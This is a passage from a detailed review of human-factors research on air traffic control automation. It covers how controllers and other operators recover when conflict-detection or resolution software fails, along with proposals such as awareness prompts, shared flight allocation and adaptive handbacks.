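| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the evidence that more automation helps in routine operation is much stronger than the evidence that it does harm when it fails. Only five of the nine experiments on failure found worse performance with more automation. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible for a hypothesis stated in advance. But the more usual two-tailed test would double the probability of getting such a result by chance, from 0.03 to 0.06 for failure performance and from 0.05 to 0.10 for awareness, and neither result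 would then be statistically significant.

The rankings do not show how large the effects were. Two systems that differed significantly received different ranks whether the gap was one second or one minute, and two that did not differ significantly received the same rank. An average of −0.34 therefore can't be converted into extra seconds of recovery time, which are needed to estimate a controller's margin.

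Coding results this way can also hide real effects in small samples. In Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment, controllers were worse at detecting a conflict with an imperfect aid than by hand, but the result is coded as no effect. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), so the finding is weaker evidence about professional controllers than it first appears, but it still leans towards the hypothesis, and coding it as zero discards that information. Sethumadhavan's experiment is among the 18 but not one of the nine that contribute results on failure.

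The most influential result comes from six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that makes decisions. The average tau for failure performance was −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable when software starts choosing actions for them, and advised keeping operators involved in decisions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern. By that reasoning, losing a conflict probe would be far safer than losing a resolver.

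The evidence for the figure is limited, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Sethumadhavan's results also suggest a different boundary. In her experiment, the large drop in awareness came one stage earlier, between software that helped people read altitudes and software that found the conflicts. The two findings could both be explained if the important step is the one where automation takes over the judgement people will have to make after a failure. A controller who has to find a missed conflict must do the analysis that a conflict probe had taken over.

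### The trade-off tested on nuclear operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the lack of real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning think it undermines the hypothesis altogether. In a 2018 exchange, they argued that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, not just in degree. On this view, a complex system's behaviour emerges from so many interactions that nobody can deduce it from laboratory averages.

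Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had no suitable air traffic experiment, but they did have data from a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they analysed how eight licensed crews carried out procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a relief valve stuck open while the crew was testing the plant's pressure relief system. The software couldn't go on to the next step, and the crew had to close a different valve to stop the plant losing coolant.

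More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the stuck valve, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most basic is that a valve failed, not the automation. The procedure software was there to help the crew deal with such faults. More help from working software could well improve fault handling, so finding no harm is weak evidence about what happens when the software itself gives wrong advice or stops.

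They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a controller could know that altitude is critical for two crossing aircraft without knowing that one of them has just left its assigned level. Recovery depends on knowing the current state, which the questionnaire did not test.

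Two objections to the finding of no effect remain. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. Eight crews may also be too few to detect an effect. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. A smaller effect could still use up a controller's whole margin in a late conflict.

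The nuclear crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight. But self-reports are uncertain evidence both for and against a problem. Willems and Truitt's controllers did not notice that monitoring had reduced their awareness, and the nuclear crews reported a problem that the performance measures did not detect.

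In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and maintained their sceptical conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios to address the question of sample size, and the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). These results make a large effect less likely in that simulator, but they do not resolve the objection that the software never failed.

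The scenarios were also limited as a test of rare failures because a valve stuck open in all four. After the first one, the crews had reason to expect it, so the later scenarios may have tested surprise poorly. Crews still varied widely in whether and how soon they found the solution, which suggests that these scenarios remained difficult and may have tested problem-solving well.

The results are also hard to apply to air traffic control because controllers may have much less time to respond. In the nuclear experiment, the first phase alone took about 30 minutes, and each crew could share the work and consult written procedures. An executive controller with a late conflict may have less than a minute before any turn would be too late. Automation that adds 20 seconds to a response might make no practical difference in a nuclear plant but cause a loss of separation in air traffic control.

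### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve has grown into a wider dispute about what researchers mean by failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions that are too narrow or too broad limit what models of human performance can explain. They reviewed three aviation events that do not fit a narrow definition. In accidents such as that of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, software acted on false information from a sensor. The software worked as designed, but the pilots still had to cope with the result.

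A narrow definition of automation failure would exclude much of the evidence on controllers. In NASA's 2008 simulation, the software kept working when aircraft left their planned paths, just as the nuclear procedure software did when the valve stuck. If a stuck valve isn't an automation failure, then an unexpected turn isn't one either, and the 75% success rate is not direct evidence for or against the lumberjack hypothesis. If both count, the nuclear experiment is evidence against the hypothesis.

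For air traffic control, it is safer to consider each type of problem separately. The hypothesis that more automation makes failures harder to handle is most plausible for missed conflicts and bad recommendations, where the controller gets no warning and has to notice that the software is wrong. It is less well supported when an aircraft does something unexpected but the software still gives alerts and helps with the solution. In an outage, the problem is how much work controllers have to take over, and more automation usually leaves them more to do, even if they are fully aware of the situation.

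Most experiments make automation fail at random, so participants have little chance to learn when to distrust it. Working controllers can learn, for example, that a tool is less reliable with climbing aircraft, and watch those aircraft more closely. That knowledge could make familiar kinds of failure easier to handle, but not a failure that nobody has seen before.

Combining different degrees of automation may not remove the risk. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) suggests that it can help when only the higher-degree aid fails but hurt when both do. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, asks whether the lumberjack effect applies to the nearly one billion people who use generative AI, and notes that researchers established it only with trained operators in bounded domains.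 But in most of the experiments behind the 2014 meta-analysis, the trained operators were students who had practised a laboratory task, so there is also little evidence on professionals with years of experience.

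## The Western Australian experiments on returning to manual control

A controller may catch one conflict that the software has missed and overlook the next, even with the same system and similar traffic. Comparing degrees of automation can't explain this, so psychologists at the University of Western Australia have looked at the person using the software. They asked students how busy and tired they felt, and how much they trusted the software, shortly before it missed a conflict. They also tested how well the students could spot conflicts without its help. If these measures predict recovery, a control room could act on them before anything fails, for instance by giving the controller back some of the work.

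### A sector with eight aircraft

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulated task in most detail. The participant watches a map of one sector, which usually holds about eight aircraft on fixed routes. Each aircraft flashes 20 seconds before it enters or leaves, and the participant accepts it or hands it off with a key press and a click. Aircraft hold a constant speed and height, so a conflict always involves two aircraft at the same height whose routes converge. The participant has to judge whether such a pair will come within 5 nautical miles of each other.

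To resolve a conflict, the participant selects both aircraft, and one of them climbs 1,000 feet. If they are not in conflict, an alarm sounds and neither aircraft moves.

The 204 participants were students, and half had an automatic resolver. As soon as they accepted the second aircraft of a conflicting pair, the software sent one of the two to a new height. The other half had only highlighting, which coloured every pair at the same height on converging routes. Some of these pairs were near misses, which would come close but stay legally separated, so the students still had to identify the conflicts and resolve them.

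Each student worked three 30-minute scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. The software kept running but missed six of the conflicts, neither resolving nor highlighting them, while the screen continued to show the automation as active. The researchers call the response to such a failure a "return to manual", but the students took over only one conflict at a time, and the software handled the next.

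### Twelve seconds slower with the resolver

The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the six conflicts they caught (p = 0.14). Students with the resolver took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones they caught. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, so if one student were picked at random from each group, the one with the resolver would be slower about 63% of the time.

For the head-on pair in the first section, a 12-second delay is longer than the whole margin if one aircraft turns, and about a third of it if both do. Lost awareness may not be the only cause of the delay. Students with highlighting had to resolve the other 24 conflicts themselves, so they had far more practice by the time the software missed one. They also raised more false alarms, by 0.63 standard deviations, so some of their speed may have come from a greater readiness to intervene before they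 were sure.

### Ratings taken before the failure

*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) was the team's first attempt at prediction. In the study, 102 students worked with the resolver and periodically rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation. The analysis separates differences between people, such as one student being generally more tired than the others, from changes within a person, such as a student who usually rates fatigue at 4 out of 10 now rating it at 6. A control room can use only the changes within a person to decide when to act.

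When students' trust in the automation rose above their own average, they responded more slowly to the next conflict it missed, as would be expected if they had become complacent. Students who trusted the automation less than most did not show this effect. More surprisingly, students who were usually less tired than others responded faster when their fatigue rose. Workload made no difference to response times.

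In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues repeated the test with the same number of students using the resolver, and added the group with highlighting. The simulation paused every three minutes for the ratings, with the aircraft still visible. The researchers averaged the last two ratings before each failure, the later of which came about three minutes ahead of it. The table gives the effect of a one-point rise in a student's own rating:

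| Rating that rose | 2022, resolver | 2025, resolver | 2025, highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | No significant effect | Odds of catching the conflict divided by 1.51 | Odds divided by 2.02; response 5.8 s slower |
| Fatigue | 5.2 s faster (students usually less tired than others) | No significant effect | Odds divided by 1.71 |
| Trust | 9.8 s slower (students usually more trusting than others) | No significant effect | Odds multiplied by 1.54 |

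The 2025 study did not replicate any of the 2022 findings on the resolver. Trust and fatigue were no longer predictors, but workload now was. Griffiths and colleagues note that the 2025 students reported more fatigue and a higher workload than the 2022 students, perhaps because they had first spent an hour on a separate test. They still handled the missed conflicts about as well.

Chance is another possible explanation. With four ratings, three effects for each and two measures of recovery, there were 24 opportunities to find a relationship in the resolver group. About one would appear by chance at the usual significance threshold, and Griffiths and colleagues report two. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the six they report in the highlighting group.

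The researchers found no evidence that the relationships truly differed between the groups, so the results for the groups combined are the safest to use. A one-point rise in workload divided the odds of catching a missed conflict by 1.75, and a one-point rise in fatigue divided them by 1.40. A one-point rise in trust multiplied them by 1.36. A student who normally caught 80% of missed conflicts would catch 70% with the rise in workload, 74% with the rise in fatigue and 84% with the rise in trust.

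The link between higher trust and better recovery contradicts both the 2022 result and the usual account of complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may mean a student has learned what the software will and won't do. The link could also reflect practice, if students became both more skilled and more comfortable with the software as the session went on.

The workload result has a similar weakness. The statistical models allowed for differences between students but not between the six missed conflicts. If some of these came during busy periods, students would have reported a higher workload and found those conflicts harder to spot. A count of the aircraft might then predict whether a student missed a conflict as well as the workload rating did, without interrupting the controller.

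### Skill at spotting conflicts by hand

A more stable predictor would let managers choose or train people in advance. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first tested how well participants could tell conflicting pairs of aircraft from harmless ones by judging when each aircraft would reach the point where their routes crossed. The participants then supervised automation that partly or fully handled conflicts. Those who had done better on the first test were faster and more accurate when the automation failed, although much of the variation remained unexplained.

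The hour-long test before the 2025 experiment was very similar. Students saw 560 pairs of aircraft for 3.5 seconds each and decided whether each pair would conflict. The two papers may therefore share some participants, in which case they are not independent evidence.

In the 2025 data, about 85% of the variation in response times was within students and only 15% was between them, so manual skill, or any other stable trait, could explain at most about 15% of it. For whether students caught the conflict at all, 63% of the variation was within students and 37% was between them. Choosing skilled people would improve the average response time, but it would do little to predict whether a particular person will be quick next time.

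For the same reason, a few simulated failures are a poor test of who recovers well. If students faced two sets of six missed conflicts, their average times on the two sets would correlate at only about 0.5. A test of manual skill with hundreds of pairs gives a much steadier score, which is a practical reason to use it instead. But the correlation between manual skill and recovery doesn't prove that practising manual detection would improve recovery. Students who learn quickly, or who want the performance bonus more, might do well at both tasks.

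### One failure instead of six

Six failures in 90 minutes teach people to expect another. The experiment on combined automation mentioned at the end of the previous section, from the same laboratory, avoided this by having the automation fail only once. Its 192 participants had highlighting, the resolver or both:

| Automation provided | What failed | Share who missed the conflict, compared with the resolver alone |
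|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | – |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Resolver only | 8 points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |

Participants who had only highlighting did far worse than those who had only the resolver. This is the opposite of what the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. It also differs from the 2025 experiment with six failures, in which the highlighting group caught about as many of the conflicts the automation missed as the resolver group did, and caught them sooner. The most obvious reason for the difference is the number of failures. Someone who has never seen the highlighting miss a conflict has good reason to check only the coloured pairs, but after the first miss they know to check the others too.

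The result also weakens the advice, drawn from the 2014 meta-analysis, that automating analysis is much safer than automating decisions. A display that directs attention can cause controllers to miss whatever it omits, even though they still make every decision. Lundberg and colleagues suspected a similar effect in Swedish control rooms.

When only the resolver failed, participants detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster with both kinds of automation than with the resolver alone, presumably because a highlighted but unresolved pair of aircraft stood out. When both failed, nothing on the display distinguished the pair.

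If the figures are taken at face value, providing both is better as long as fewer than about 35% of the resolver's failures also disable the highlighting. The share may well be higher with a real resolver, since it can't resolve a conflict that the detection software has missed, and the same software would probably drive the highlighting. The 35% threshold is also very uncertain, because the 8-point improvement could easily be chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, so that improvement amounts to about four people. The 42-point difference amounts to about 20 and is much less likely to be chance.

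### Handing work back in time

Predicting recovery is meant to support adaptive automation, which changes how much the software does according to the state of the person using it. A system that waits for performance to drop may react too late, because the first sign of trouble could be a missed conflict. A warning three minutes ahead would leave enough time to change what the software does, but probably not to bring in a colleague, who would first have to learn the traffic.

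It is less clear whether the system should shift work to the controller or to the software. Returning some tasks to a bored, inattentive controller may restore attention. But in 2025 the students caught fewer missed conflicts when they were busier or more tired than usual, so giving more work to someone in that state could cause the error that the switch is meant to prevent. Giving more work to the software would relieve the controller but leave them less involved if the software then failed. The best time to hand tasks back may therefore be well before the controller is struggling. After that, reducing the traffic or postponing less urgent work would probably be safer.

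The predictions would also need to be much more accurate. Suppose that a controller would miss 20% of the conflicts that the software misses, and that the controller's workload ratings typically vary by about one point around their average. Using the combined 2025 result, a system set to switch before 80% of the potential misses would do roughly this in 100 cases:

| | Controller would have missed the conflict | Controller would have caught it |
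|---|---|---|
| System switches | 16 | 49 |
| System does not switch | 4 | 31 |

Only one switch in four would be needed. For half of them to be needed, a one-point rise in workload would have to divide the odds of catching the conflict by about 5.4, rather than 1.75. Combining several measures might improve the prediction, though not by much if they all reflect the same busy traffic. Unneeded switches can also cause harm, because each one changes who is responsible for what, and the controller can lose track.

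Controllers also could not stop every three minutes to rate themselves. Griffiths and colleagues suggest eye tracking and heart rate as possible substitutes, but they note doubts about how well such signals reflect a person's mental state. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) tested a system of this kind with 14 professional Italian controllers. It estimated their vigilance from brain activity and eye movements while they supervised highly automated traffic around an airport. When vigilance fell, the system returned some tasks to them, such as formally accepting each aircraft.

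Each controller worked one scenario with the automation fixed at its highest level and one with adaptive automation. Vigilance fell during long periods of high automation, and the adaptive system kept the controllers more involved. The comparison doesn't show that the brain measurements were necessary, because returning the same tasks to the controllers every 20 minutes might have worked as well. The scenarios also contained hardly any conflicts, so they tested attention more than recovery. The Western Australian experiments, by contrast, measured responses to failures but never switched the automation in response to a rating.

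Di Flumeri and colleagues used low vigilance as the trigger, whereas Aricò, Borghini and colleagues used workload in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016). The two triggers could require opposite changes in automation, so a working system would have to distinguish an underloaded controller from an overloaded one.

Another option is to let controllers decide when to switch. Johnson reviews experiments in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they could change the automation themselves. Automation that switched in response to their performance sometimes increased their workload and fatigue. But controllers who don't notice their awareness slipping, like those in Willems and Truitt's experiment, may not ask for work back when they most need it.

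### From students to licensed controllers

The students in the 2025 experiment had 25 minutes of instruction, half an hour of manual practice and five minutes on the automation. Their task also left out much of recovery, because selecting the right pair of aircraft always resolved the conflict. Nobody had to choose a manoeuvre, check for a third aircraft or wait for a pilot. No conflicts arose from aircraft climbing or descending to a planned level, although such aircraft were involved in most of the losses of separation in NASA's three-hour runs. The response times therefore mostly measure how long it takes to notice a conflict and can't simply be added to a controller's margin.

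Licensed controllers would probably notice conflicts faster than students, and they have ways of coping with a high workload that students haven't learned, such as putting off less urgent tasks. A rise in workload might therefore predict their misses less well. Manual skill might also be a weaker predictor, because selection and training remove most of the weak performers. If skill correlated at 0.4 with recovery among students, and controllers varied half as much in skill, the correlation among controllers would be only about 0.2. It could be higher if controllers lost the skill at different rates after years with automation.

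The effect of highlighting seems more likely to carry over to experienced controllers, because they also have to decide where to look, and years of reliable highlighting would give them even more reason to ignore unmarked aircraft. Metzger and Parasuraman's result with certified controllers weakly supports this.

The newer *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* uses more realistic traffic. Its simulated sector comes from a French civil aviation school and holds more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts at once. Participants work for eight minutes with high automation, then eight with tools like today's, and finally eight with high automation that malfunctions. Because the malfunctions come last, their effects are hard to separate from those of fatigue and practice.

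If each controller could experience only one unexpected failure, a direct test on licensed controllers would need about 90 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30% to 50%. The Western Australian laboratory can recruit that many students, but the tests on professionals have usually had between 3 and 16 controllers.

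## Delft and Linköping studies on keeping controllers ready to take over

The Western Australian researchers tried to predict when a person would miss a conflict. Engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and Linköping University in Sweden have instead tried to change what controllers do while the software is working, so that they are better prepared when it fails. The Delft researchers gave supervisors an extra task to keep them involved, and later proposed leaving controllers in full charge of some flights. The Linköping researchers proposed having software request the controller's help before the software reaches its limits.

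### Questions about the traffic

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) used awareness questions to make supervisors look at the traffic. Such questions are normally used to measure what a controller knows.

Eight volunteers (four Delft staff and four students) watched software control a simplified sector with about 12 aircraft. None was a professional controller, though all had taken part in similar experiments. Roughly every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar display showed a yes-or-no question and a bar counting down the 30 seconds allowed for an answer. Participants could check the radar for the answer. The window also showed a running count of right and wrong answers, with unanswered questions counted as wrong. The count was meant to motivate participants and could show them when they had misread the traffic.

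The questions followed Endsley's three levels of awareness. A low-level question might be whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type, and a middle-level one whether an aircraft would enter the sector within a given number of minutes. A high-level question might be whether one aircraft needed to overtake a second to avoid a conflict with a third. Every participant received two sets of questions, one covering the low and middle levels and the other the middle and high levels. The researchers could compare the two sets, but could not tell whether either was better than no questions, because every run included them.

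Seven minutes into some of the 11-minute runs, an alarm sounded and the software and the questions stopped. The participant then had to control all the traffic for the remaining four minutes and resolve four conflicts. The simulation ran at twice normal speed, so the conflicts came quickly. Half of the failures came after seven minutes of supervision, and half after 29 minutes spread over three runs. *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, Kim's master's thesis on the same experiment, cites research finding that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where little happens for more than half an hour. The longer period therefore ended about when attention should start to fail.

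Participants rated their workload every two minutes. Their ratings jumped when the software failed, but the peak was lower after the higher-level questions. The difference was significant in the first rating after the failure, one minute into manual control (p = 0.035). The jump was smallest when participants had answered higher-level questions before a late failure. If the researchers tested all five ratings in a run, they had about a 23% chance of at least one false positive, but they had predicted a difference in this one.

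The higher-level questions did not clearly improve safety or efficiency. Nobody lost separation in any of the 32 takeovers, so that measure could not improve. The short-term conflict alert was active for slightly less of the time after the higher-level questions, but the difference was not significant, and participants gave about as many instructions as after the easier ones. The experiment did not measure how long participants took to give their first effective instruction, so it provides no direct evidence about recovery time. A lower workload could still help, since the Western Australian students caught fewer missed conflicts when they were busier than usual. But an alarm alerted the Delft participants to the failure, so they never had to notice one themselves.

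Some participants found the higher-level questions unclear and guessed the answers. Those who started with an early failure found the questions both more useful and more annoying than the others did. Kim and colleagues concluded that the tool was probably too distracting for a working control room, and that it gave supervisors no practice at controlling aircraft. They suggested using it in training instead, where a trainee could watch the software handle traffic well while the questions drew attention to what mattered. Distraction would do less harm there because nobody relies on a trainee to catch a failure. The experiment did not test whether trainees would learn more this way. AUTOPACE, a European research project, also considered training as a way to prepare controllers for automation failures.

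### Fictional aircraft

Some airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags to keep security staff alert, because real weapons are rare. Badea adapted this idea to air traffic control in *Gamification*, another Delft master's thesis. Software controlled the real aircraft, while the supervisor steered a few fictional ones among them by hand. The fictional aircraft were blue to distinguish them from real traffic. The software ignored them, so the supervisor had to resolve any conflicts they caused.

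Sixteen students and staff members supervised about 11 real aircraft for 67 minutes. Eight of them also had to steer about two fictional aircraft at any given time. Everyone had to report anomalies in the software's work, such as an aircraft leaving by the wrong exit, coming too close to restricted airspace or losing separation. Then the software failed, the fictional aircraft disappeared, and the participants controlled the real traffic by hand for nearly 12 minutes.

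All 16 participants reported all seven anomalies, including one more than an hour into the run, when most of them were bored. But they knew which kinds of anomaly to look for, and one occurred about every ten minutes. Participants said this helped keep them alert. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well people would monitor software that rarely goes wrong.

After the failure, the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they dismissed the alert or how efficiently they steered the aircraft. With eight people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.5 standard deviations. The clearest difference was in mouse use. Participants without fictional aircraft clicked far more after the failure than before it, while the others clicked at a steadier rate. Badea takes the steadier clicking as a sign of a smoother takeover, but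 the difference partly follows from the design, because only the group with fictional aircraft had anything to steer before the failure.

Five of the eight participants with fictional aircraft reported close calls that were not anomalies, compared with one of the other eight. Badea interprets this as better awareness. It could also mean that they were more willing to report anything unusual, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Two participants, both of whom had supervised with fictional aircraft, lost separation between real aircraft about nine minutes after the failure. Two cases against none are too few to suggest that the fictional aircraft did any harm.

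The fictional aircraft may have competed with the real ones for attention. The four participants who treated them like real traffic were slower to report the one staged loss of separation than the four who gave them less importance. Removing the fictional aircraft when the automation fails creates another problem, because supervisors who have included them in their picture of the traffic must revise that picture just as they take over.

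### MINIMA and the timing of a handback

The European project MINIMA tried to detect when controllers lost attention and respond to it. According to Badea, its researchers distinguished between failing to notice a problem and failing to understand the traffic well enough to deal with it. When automation misses a conflict, the controller has to notice the problem and understand the traffic, whereas an outage mainly requires understanding.

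Di Flumeri and De Crescenzio, who worked on MINIMA, also led the test of the vigilance-triggered system described in the previous section. In the Delft doctoral dissertation *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), De Rooij points out that this system often set the level of automation too high or too low, because it reconsidered the level only every five minutes and had only two levels to choose from. Controllers in NASA's 2008 simulation had less than five minutes' warning of every late conflict, so a system this slow could not restore attention in time for such a conflict, though it might keep a controller more attentive over a whole shift.

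### Giving whole flights to the software

Most automation takes over one part of the work, such as conflict detection, for every flight. De Rooij argues that this often saves less effort than expected, because checking the software's solution may take a controller as long as finding one. *Expected Teamwork Attributes Between Human Operator and Automation in Air Traffic Control* (2022) also warns that permanently assigning some tasks to people and others to machines can leave controllers out of the loop and cause more surprises.

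The Maastricht centre is developing a different arrangement. Software would take complete charge of the simpler flights in a sector, while the controller would still look for conflicts, choose solutions and give instructions for the rest. This should preserve awareness if, as the National Research Council thought, controllers remember traffic by making decisions about it. It should also give them regular practice at the skills they would need in a failure.

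De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, call a flight "basic" if it needs little monitoring or thought. They note that assigning the software only flights that need no instructions would save controllers little work, since they already give such flights little attention. The software therefore has to take some flights that need active control.

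In a first simulation, six controllers could hand any flight to the software and take it back. They mostly ignored the system's suggestions about which flights to hand over. Most also rejected giving the software one area and the controller another, and preferred to divide flights by how they might affect one another. Most important for recovery, controllers seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over, as if these had dropped out of their mental picture. If so, the arrangement keeps controllers aware of their own flights but not of those they would have to take back in an outage.

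In a later experiment, De Rooij added a single flight to pictures of real traffic and asked Maastricht controllers how complex that flight was. Their judgements differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights, so one rule for assigning flights might suit most controllers. Flights were complex mainly because they might interact with others. A basic flight may therefore stop being basic when another aircraft turns towards it, leaving the software with a harder problem than the controller had delegated.

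The last and most realistic experiment compared two ways of choosing flights for the software, by the traffic stream they belonged to or by their likely interactions. Controllers preferred the second, which was also slightly more efficient. These results support dividing flights between controllers and software as a way to share routine work. But De Rooij left automation failures out of the research, so there is no direct evidence that controllers who keep some flights recover better than those who supervise them all.

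### Conflicts between a controller's flight and the software's

When a controller and the software share a sector, a flight under one may come into conflict with a flight under the other. How often this could happen depends on how many flights the software has. Sixteen aircraft form 120 possible pairs, which divide as follows:

| Flights under the software | Pairs both under the controller | Mixed pairs | Pairs both under the software |
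|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 48 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 64 | 28 |
| 12 | 6 | 48 | 66 |

When flights are split evenly between a human controller and software, more than half of all pairs are mixed, with one flight under each. If the flights were assigned at random, about half of the conflicts would be mixed too. This is a good reason to assign flights by interaction, so that two flights likely to come into conflict have the same controller, human or software.

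De Rooij and colleagues describe three ways to deal with the mixed conflicts that remain:

- The controller resolves the conflict, or hands over the second flight so that the software controls both.
- The software proposes a solution, which goes ahead if the controller accepts it or, in another version, unless the controller rejects it in time.
- The software steers its own flight around the controller's.

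The first option leaves the decision to the controller, who may know little about the delegated flight. The second requires the controller to check a proposal, which is the work delegation was supposed to avoid. The third requires least from the controller, but one aircraft has to make the whole manoeuvre, even if moving the other would be more efficient. Any of the three would be safer than no agreed rule, because without one the controller and the software could order opposing turns, as they sometimes did in NASA's 2008 simulation.

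Controllers elsewhere have also found it difficult to handle a mixture of automated and manually guided aircraft. *Automation and Human Factors in future Air Traffic Management* describes a preliminary study in which seven controllers worked manually, with full automation, and with automation whose flight paths they could change. They rated their workload higher when working manually than with full automation, but said in interviews that the mixed traffic was difficult. De Rooij found that some conflicts between automated and manually guided aircraft were avoidable. Software would cause fewer of them if it could give the same instructions as a controller and followed the same agreements on how traffic should cross into neighbouring airspace.

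Reducing mixed conflicts has a drawback for recovery, because a controller whose flights never meet the software's has little reason to look at the software's flights. Suppose the software fails while it has 8 of the 16 aircraft. The controller is suddenly responsible for all 120 pairs of aircraft, after practicing on only 28, less than a quarter of them. This increase may be less serious if the delegated flights really are simple, since few of the extra pairs would need attention soon. To test this, researchers would have to stop the software without warning and record how long controllers took to find the first conflict involving a delegated flight.

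### Asking for help before the limit

In the Delft experiments, the software failed without warning. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, consider software that can predict when it will need a person. In their design, the software resolves conflicts and gives instructions, while the controller sets goals for the traffic and coordinates with other sectors. If the software predicts a decision that it can't or isn't allowed to make alone, it requests the controller's input early, so that an alarm is not the controller's first notice of the problem.

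Their example is a conflict between two aircraft whose paths cross at the same height. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this would take it too close to the next sector. Aircraft must typically stay at least half the separation minimum, or 2.5 miles, from the boundary. A left turn is allowed but makes the flight longer. A controller could ask the neighbouring controller for permission to turn the aircraft right, but the software cannot.

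The workspace handles the problem in four steps. First, the software detects that it needs help. Next, it determines whether, when and how to ask. The controller then considers the question, coordinates with the neighbour if necessary, and replies. Finally, the software carries out the right turn if the answer is yes and the left turn if it is no.

The wording of the question determines how much the controller has to find out before answering. If the question were whether to turn the aircraft left or right, the controller would have to study the traffic first. The proposed message is a request to fly 1.7 miles closer to the boundary than the rule allows, with a note that there is no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller can then decide whether the shorter route is worth a call to the next sector.

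The software times the question by working back from the last moment at which the turn would still be effective. It must ask early enough to leave the controller a fixed minimum time to reply, but no earlier than a limit the controller can adjust. Between these two points, it uses information such as eye tracking and the controller's activity on the system to look for a quiet moment. If it finds none, or the controller does not reply, the software uses the left turn, which makes the flight a little longer but keeps the aircraft separated.

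Nylin and colleagues do not say how many seconds the minimum should be. In NASA's test with hidden traffic, controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in only about half of the conflicts. If controllers took as long to answer the software's questions, a 30-second minimum would be too short for about half of the questions asked at the last moment, even if controllers did not have to call another sector.

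The researchers did not test the workspace with controllers. The software it requires did not exist, so they scripted its solutions in a simulator and used the playback to work out the order and timing of the steps. This exercise showed that the design is consistent in one example, but it produced no response times or success rates. They later renamed the design the Reduced Autonomy Workspace. It became part of a project funded by the Swedish Transport Administration, in which Linköping researchers develop such ideas with experts and evaluate prototypes, according to iVis Group's *F Auto*.

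Even if it works as intended, the workspace can help only when the software detects that it has reached its limit. If the software misses a conflict, it won't prompt the controller about it, and in an outage it can't send prompts at all. Nylin and colleagues reserve the design for situations that are not critical and leave the rest to alarms and backup systems. The workspace could still prevent some late handovers by allowing problems to be resolved before they become urgent.

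The design may also make the remaining failures harder to handle. It is meant to spare controllers the details of individual aircraft and the work of monitoring the software, whereas the Delft questions were meant to make people examine those details. Controllers using the workspace could still look at the radar display, but would have less reason to. After a shift spent on goals and coordination, they might be able to resolve a conflict the software flagged, as NASA's controllers did after looking at a blank screen, but they would be poorly prepared to find one it had missed.

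## How fast manual control skills fade

A controller who spends a shift on goals and coordination may lose track of individual aircraft, and years of such shifts could also weaken the ability to find and resolve conflicts by hand. Both losses slow a recovery, but they need different remedies. Awareness can lapse within minutes, and a controller can rebuild it by studying the display, as NASA's controllers did when the hidden traffic reappeared. Manual skill fades over months or years, and a controller who has lost it may still miss the conflict after studying the display.

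Simulations of automation failures mostly measure lapses in awareness during short periods of inactivity, because experimenters can't keep controllers out of practice for years to see how their skills fade. NASA's longest runs lasted three hours, and the participants already had skills from years of manual work.

In 1998 the National Research Council said that nobody knew how much controllers' skills fade, and it suggested a 1989 model of forgetting by Rose as a starting point for deciding how often controllers would need to practise. No study seems to have tested controllers' manual skills repeatedly over years of work with automation. The closest measurement covers a few months, and the other evidence comes from surveys, students and pilots.

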